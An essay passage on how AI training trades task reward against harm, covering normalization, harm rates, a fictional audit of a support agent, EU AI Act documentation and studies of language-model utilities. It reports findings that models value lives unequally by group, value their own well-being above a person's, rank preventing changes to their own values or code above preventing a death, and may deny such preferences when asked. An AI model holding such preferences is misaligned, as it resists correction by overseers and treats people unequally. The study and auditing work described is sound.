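Each fallback leads to a different policy. In the second row, the residents already face 10 collisions a day from other vehicles, so even the fast robot is a great improvement for them, and they get the worst of the three deals. Someone who considers the existing danger unjust has no reason to accept that result. If the fallback is a street with no robots and no collisions, the operator has nothing to offer the residents under this rule, because no deal can make them better off.

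Nash's rule avoids Sen's result because the fallback enters every comparison. In the earlier example, adding the option (0, 50) changes nothing unless it becomes the fallback, in which case (10, 5) beats (7, 0) by 450 to 350. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which treats Nash's solution as a form of normalization, notes that every such rule depends on irrelevant alternatives unless it ignores unanimous preferences or makes one party a dictator. All of these rules are also vulnerable to lying. For example, an operator could get a better deal by exaggerating how many parcels it would deliver without a deal.

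The fallback is easier to discuss than a penalty weight because people can investigate what would happen if the robot never arrived. But when the two "parties" are scores inside a training program, there is no real negotiation that could fail, so the designer has to invent the fallback.

### Equal say for moral theories

Philosophers have a similar problem when they are unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to choose the action with the highest expected value, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true, but the theories don't measure value in a common unit. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue for rescaling each theory's values to have the same variance over the possible options, in order to give equally probable theories equal influence on the choice.

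The article rejects range normalization with an example. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1 percent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories' ranges are equalized, the lie is as bad under the second theory as the whole difference between the best and worst outcomes under the first. Sophie would then have to tell the truth even if she gave the second theory only a 0.000001 percent chance. Equalizing variance instead reduces the influence of a theory that sorts nearly all options into two distant groups. The article's main argument for equal variance is that it follows from several sets of assumptions about what it means to give theories an equal say.

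The strongest objection is that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly, and that scaling up a theory that treats most decisions as unimportant misrepresents it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories an equal say shows how they really compare. They reply that some adjustment may still be wise, to prevent an improbable theory with enormous stakes from controlling every decision, and that if there is no true comparison, we still need some principled way to act. Sen had doubted that any such rule was especially fair, since several are similarly symmetric. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by one of Cotton-Barratt's collaborators, says that their joint search for a principled normalization failed "in a certain sense".

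Their argument also counts against a common practice in AI training. They calculate variance over all the decisions a person might face, because normalizing each decision separately makes every decision equally important to every theory and can produce cycles. Language-model methods such as GDPO do normalize separately, within each group of answers. With only two answers, this makes the gap between them equally large on every score. Suppose three equally weighted scores rank three answers as follows:

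| Score | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Safety | C | A | B |

In a group of only A and B, A beats B on two of the three scores. By the same count, B beats C and C beats A. Training on such pairs would favor a different answer depending on which two the model wrote.

It is also doubtful that task reward and safety cost should have equal influence. Equal treatment makes sense for two theories when we can't tell which is true, but deliveries and collisions both matter, and the question is how much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that their method could help a government weigh goods with no common measure, such as economic development and the environment. A designer could likewise use equal variance as a starting point, but that gives no reason to keep it once the designer has an opinion about how many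 deliveries are worth a collision.

### Measuring who is made worse off

Part of the difficulty comes from crude measures of harm. In medicine, a treatment can be best on average and still leave many patients worse off than a milder one would have. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this directly with the harm rate, the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. They then train on

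outcome − β · harm rate

In one example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total by 1 point, to 29, and halves the harm rate, sparing two patients. The switch is therefore worthwhile if β, the penalty per patient harmed, is above 0.5 points.

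This unit is easier to understand than a reward model's score, and it reveals losses that an average conceals. It has two weaknesses apart from the choice of β. The harm rate treats a slight loss and a catastrophe alike, although Li and colleagues also define a harm value that measures the size of the loss. And nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments, so the rate depends on an assumed correlation between the two outcomes. For normally distributed outcomes, their formula is

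harm rate = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means are 6 and 5 and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36 percent at a correlation of 0 and 13 percent at 0.9. The data can't show which is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

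They applied the method to simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients, with four combinations of drugs. With a correlation of 0, they estimated:

| β | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm ignored | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

All the trained policies did better than historical treatment choices, which gave an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 38.3 percent. At a β of 3, the policy that ignores harm scores 6.063 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26, while the one trained to avoid harm scores only 4.96, even though it was trained on this standard. Estimation error could explain this, as could the fact that training discounts later outcomes and the evaluation doesn't. At a β of 7, the policy trained to avoid harm scores higher, at 4.64 compared with 4.19.

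The table does not determine which β to choose either. Raising β from 3 to 5 lowers the outcome score by 0.21 and spares about 4 patients in 100 from harm. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the outcome score means to a patient. It also depends on the reference action, since a harm rate relative to the mildest drugs would differ from one relative to no treatment. Li and colleagues show that a limit on the harm rate can replace β, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

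### Values with no common measure

Some philosophers would say that the search for a rate is a mistake. Joseph Raz argued that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. His test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose a council can't say whether the fast policy, at 30 parcels, is better than the careful one. If the two were equal, one extra parcel would make the fast policy better. But the council may be just as undecided at 31 parcels, which would mean the two weren't equal. Ruth Chang proposes that such options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. On both views, there may be no exact number of parcels that makes up for a collision.

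The standard reply is that any choice of policy implies a rate anyway. A council that lets the robot leave the depot has accepted some risk of a collision in exchange for parcels. Choosing the medium policy over the other two implies a rate between 3 and 7 parcels per collision, whether or not anyone had a rate in mind.

The reply is weaker than it seems. A single choice reveals only a range of exchange rates, and a person who chooses between incommensurable options hasn't necessarily judged one to be better. The same council could reasonably choose differently next time. Raz's view is therefore compatible with the fact that people have to act.

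Using different exchange rates for different decisions can be wasteful. Suppose a council oversees two districts with identical robots, and picks the careful policy in one and the fast policy in the other. Together the districts deliver 50 parcels a day with 2 collisions. The medium policy in both would deliver 54 parcels with the same 2 collisions. A rate of 8 parcels per collision or a rate of 2 might be defensible, but using one in each district loses 4 parcels a day without reducing collisions.

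## Auditing the exchange rate

A council that has settled on 5 parcels per collision still has to find out whether the developer trained the robot at that rate. The rate may appear in a document, in the training code or nowhere, and the trained robot may not behave in line with it. An auditor can work out the rate from the training records, measure it from the robot's choices, or do both and compare the results.

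### What to ask the developer for

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that combines the scores, with its weights and thresholds | The rate in points | What a point stands for |
| The unit and zero point of each score | How many completed tasks make up for one harm | Whether a later step rescales the scores |
| Normalization statistics, saved at each update | The rate that training applied at that moment | Whether the system learned to act on it |
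| The history of any Lagrange multiplier | The shadow price of the cost limit, if the multiplier settled | Whether the limit was sensible |
| Results at neighboring weights or limits | How much task performance a further cut in harm takes away | Trade-offs that no run tried |

Zero points are easy to overlook, but they matter whenever the rule includes a cost limit, a threshold or a product of scores.

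The weights can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a checklist for each question and gives every item a weight. The model's instructions define an essential item as a critical fact or safety check whose omission invalidates the answer. But if the score is just the sum of the weighted items, enough points for style could make up for a missed safety check. An auditor would need the code that calculates the score and the generated weights for a sample of prompts.

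Auditors also need a sample of scored answers, because the rate applies only to harms that the scoring detects. If a leak detector misses half of all leaks, the average penalty for a real leak is half what the formula implies.

### A fictional audit

Suppose a company trains a language-model agent to handle support tickets and gives it access to customer records. A completed ticket earns 1 point. Sending a customer's details to the wrong person has a safety cost of 100, and the penalty weight is 1. The company's documentation therefore states that one data leak equals 100 completed tickets.

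The auditor reads the training code and finds that it divides each score by its running standard deviation. By the end of training, the agent completed 80 percent of tickets and leaked data on 1 percent. The earlier formula for yes-or-no scores, √(p(1 − p)), gives standard deviations of 0.40 for the task reward and 100 × 0.0995 = 9.95 for the cost. A leak subtracts 100 / 9.95 = 10.05 from the normalized score, and a completed ticket adds 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. The rate is

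N = 10.05 / 2.5 ≈ 4

One leak equals four completed tasks, not 100. The saved statistics show that the rate was even lower earlier in training:

| Stage | Tickets completed | Tickets with a leak | Standard deviation of reward | Standard deviation of cost | Tasks per leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 30.0 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 70% | 4% | 0.46 | 19.6 | 2.3 |
| End | 80% | 1% | 0.40 | 9.9 | 4.0 |

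The difference changes which tickets are worth attempting. If the penalty for a leak equals the reward for 100 tasks, attempting a ticket the agent is sure to complete beats declining it as long as the chance of a leak is below 1 percent. If the penalty equals the reward for four tasks, the threshold is 25 percent. The reasoning is the same as for the indifference point for cars.

The auditor then tests whether the scale of the cost matters, which can be done without any training. The auditor takes the saved scores from a few thousand attempts, doubles every leak cost and runs the company's code on them again. The normalized scores stay the same because the standard deviation doubles too. Training with a cost of 10 or 1,000 instead of the documented 100 would therefore have produced the same agent.

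For the expensive version, the company trains three more agents and runs each on 20,000 test tickets:

| Agent | Tasks per leak at the end | Tickets completed per 1,000 | Leaks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 800 | 10 |
| Leak cost doubled | 4.0 | 800 | 10 |
| Leak cost doubled, standard deviations frozen at the original's final values | 8.0 | 770 | 5 |
| Penalty weight doubled | 11.9 | 770 | 5 |

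Doubling the leak cost changes behavior only when the standard deviations don't change with it. The last two agents complete 30 fewer tickets per 1,000 and cause 5 fewer leaks, so they give up six tickets for each leak they avoid. That trade lowers the score if the exchange rate is 4 tickets per leak and raises it if the rate is 8 or 11.9. The company can now ask its customers or a regulator whether completing 30 more tickets is worth five more leaks.

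The audit needs many test tickets. With only 1,000 per agent, the auditor would be comparing about 10 leaks with about 5, a difference that chance often produces. With 20,000, the counts would be about 200 and 100, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Training results also vary from run to run, so a real audit would train each version several times, perhaps using a smaller model to save money.

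Without the low-compute test, the second row would be hard to interpret, because behavior might also stay the same if both rates favor the same policy or if training stopped too early. The covariances of the saved scores also indicate whether the next small update would make the agent safer.

### Reward Reports

The company's mistake is easy to make. Someone writes down a rate, someone else later adds normalization, and nobody updates the document. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format that could catch this kind of mistake. A Reward Report records what a system optimizes for, why its designers chose that objective and what they expect to happen. The designers revise it as they change the system or learn how it behaves in use.

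The main contrast is with model cards, a common format that describes a trained model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards would leave out why designers chose a learning method and what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. Their concern extends beyond the reward formula. For example, a traffic model's recommended routes depend on whether it minimizes travel time or fuel, but the traffic can also change when many drivers follow a recommendation. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, discusses how rewards are defined alongside other risky design choices, such as how far ahead a system plans and what information it receives.

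A useful report on the support agent would give the exchange rate for every version as a number, with its units and normalization. Its writers would then have to explain why the rate fell from 100 to about four in the version that introduced normalization. A report that described the objective only as "completed tickets and privacy" would not show this drop.

The proposal includes example reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. Gilbert and colleagues also keep a public repository where others can contribute reports. The examples show that researchers can apply the format to very different systems, but they aren't evidence that Meta or DeepMind uses it to manage its own training.

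### Documentation under EU law

The EU AI Act's *Annex IV* lists what developers of high-risk AI systems will have to document. The list includes "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. Developers must also include dated and signed test reports and describe any trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

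This wording doesn't mention an exchange rate, but it could cover one. An authority could argue that a penalty weight is a parameter whose relevance the developer has to explain, and a developer could reply that naming the objectives is enough. The clause on trade-offs concerns only ways of meeting the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, so it may or may not cover trading completed tickets against leaks.

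The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since July 27, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. The amendments also simplify the paperwork for smaller companies. A system on the market before its start date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether a new penalty weight would count as a significant change.

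The delivery robot would probably be regulated differently. Under the amendments, most of the Act does not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

Annex XI covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. As adopted in 2024, it also requires documentation of what the model is designed to optimize for, but it has no clause on trade-offs. For the most capable models, it also requires a description of alignment and fine-tuning. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025 under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments change only the dates they specifically address.

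Neither annex gives the public a right to read the documents, so researchers and residents have to rely on what the developer publishes. Developers supply the documents to regulators on request, and the regulators must protect trade secrets. Under the amendments, other public bodies, such as those that protect fundamental rights, should send requests for documentation to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale.

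### What developers publish

Some developers have described parts of their rewards in research papers. OpenAI reported that it trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplied helpfulness by safety, and Meta published the 0.15 safety threshold it used for Llama 2. Neither disclosure is enough to calculate the exchange rate for a particular harm, such as a minor data leak, because the rate also depends on how the grader scores that harm.

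Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model and its test results. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview as early evidence that a model's preferences shift with who asks and how. Such findings are useful to an auditor, but they describe the trained model. Many different rewards could have produced the same behavior, so an auditor can't infer the penalty weight from it.

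### Estimating a rate from choices

An auditor without access to training records can ask the model to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models. They gave each model pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They required an answer of A or B and asked each question with the options in both orders.

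They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the values that best fit the model's choices through

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

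To get exchange rates, the researchers varied the number of people or other units in each outcome and fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

with separate values of a and b for each group of people. If two groups have the same slope a, one member of the first group is worth e^((b₁ − b₂) / a) members of the second. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It's unlikely that any developer wrote these rates into a reward, so documentation of the reward wouldn't reveal them.

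In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium ran a similar test on newer models and found that most of them valued lives unequally by race. GPT-5 valued most groups almost equally but valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others, while Grok 4 Fast valued all groups roughly equally. This replication supports the claim that the method keeps finding large ratios, but it shares the method's weaknesses.

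One weakness is that a large ratio doesn't require a strong preference. Suppose every utility has a standard deviation of 1 and the rate between two groups is 10 to 1:

| Slope a | Gap between b₁ and b₂ | How often the model saves the favored group when the groups are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% |

In the second row, the model only slightly prefers one group, but group size affects its choices so little that the other group must be ten times larger to offset that preference. Calling both cases "10 lives for one" hides how they differ.

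### How much the question matters

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries came from forcing it to choose. GPT-4o compared lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose that option for every pair. When the researchers removed the option, the countries' scores were unequal again.

The neutral answers could mean that GPT-4o values the lives equally, or only that it has learned to give a neutral answer to sensitive questions. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference if someone asks about it directly. Forced choices are also useful in an audit because an agent often can't stay neutral, as when it must either send the message or not. Still, a tie-breaking habit is weak evidence that a model would sacrifice 10 people for one.

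The wording is also a problem, because the question asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and each option mentions only the people who are saved. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news instead of a decision about who lives. News that doctors cured someone of a disease also implies that the person had it, which is worse news in a country where the disease is rare. Preferring the other option for that reason wouldn't mean the model values that person's life less. Stating who dies as well as who survives in each option would remove much of this ambiguity.

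Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their utilities were stable by translating the questions, adding typing errors, changing the phrasing and option labels, and placing questions inside long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions, but a strong correlation across hundreds of outcomes doesn't guarantee a stable exchange rate. The utilities run from about −3 to 3, and with a slope of 0.5, a shift of only 0.35 in one group's utility doubles its rate.

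Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task around the question changed models' exchange rates but left their rankings mostly the same. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money equivalent to a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or code above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing the school essay, two when writing the video script and none in the other contexts.

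The 2.47 figure probably overstates the effect. It compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, so random error alone would push it above 1. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. The researchers also calculate the rate by dividing one utility by another, with "no change" set at zero, so the rate is unstable for outcomes close to zero. They leave open whether the context changed the models' preferences or their guesses about what the user wanted. An auditor has to allow for both, because either can change what a model does.

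*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much they would pay for hotel features such as a view or club access. Rewording the scenarios barely changed the amounts for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It changed them more for GPT-4o, and some amounts became negative for Llama 3.3 70B. An auditor should therefore measure how much rewording changes each model's estimates before relying on a single one.

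### From stated choices to conduct

Even a stable set of choices may not predict what a model does in its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, with fitted utilities that predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the results without seeing the promises.

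| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging a strong effort, against the normal prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better or worse work, but offering an outcome they preferred had no detectable effect on its quality. This is good evidence against treating the measured utilities as general motives, but weaker evidence about exchange rates, which need not affect effort at all. A support agent could put the same care into every ticket and still accept too many leaks. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

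The auditor could test the support agent most directly by giving it realistic tickets about invented customers, varying the chance that a reply causes a leak, and recording which tickets it attempts. The tickets should arrive in several forms, such as emails, chats and spreadsheets, because context may affect the agent's choices. If the agent attempts tickets with a leak risk of up to 5 percent and declines the rest, it behaves as if one leak canceled out 20 completed tasks, although the figure in its reward is four.

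The agent may have learned more caution than its reward calls for, in which case further training on the same reward could remove the excess. Or it may overestimate the risk. An agent that mistakes a 5 percent risk for a 25 percent one would decline the same tickets at a rate of four tasks per leak, and it would cause more leaks once it learned to estimate the risk correctly.
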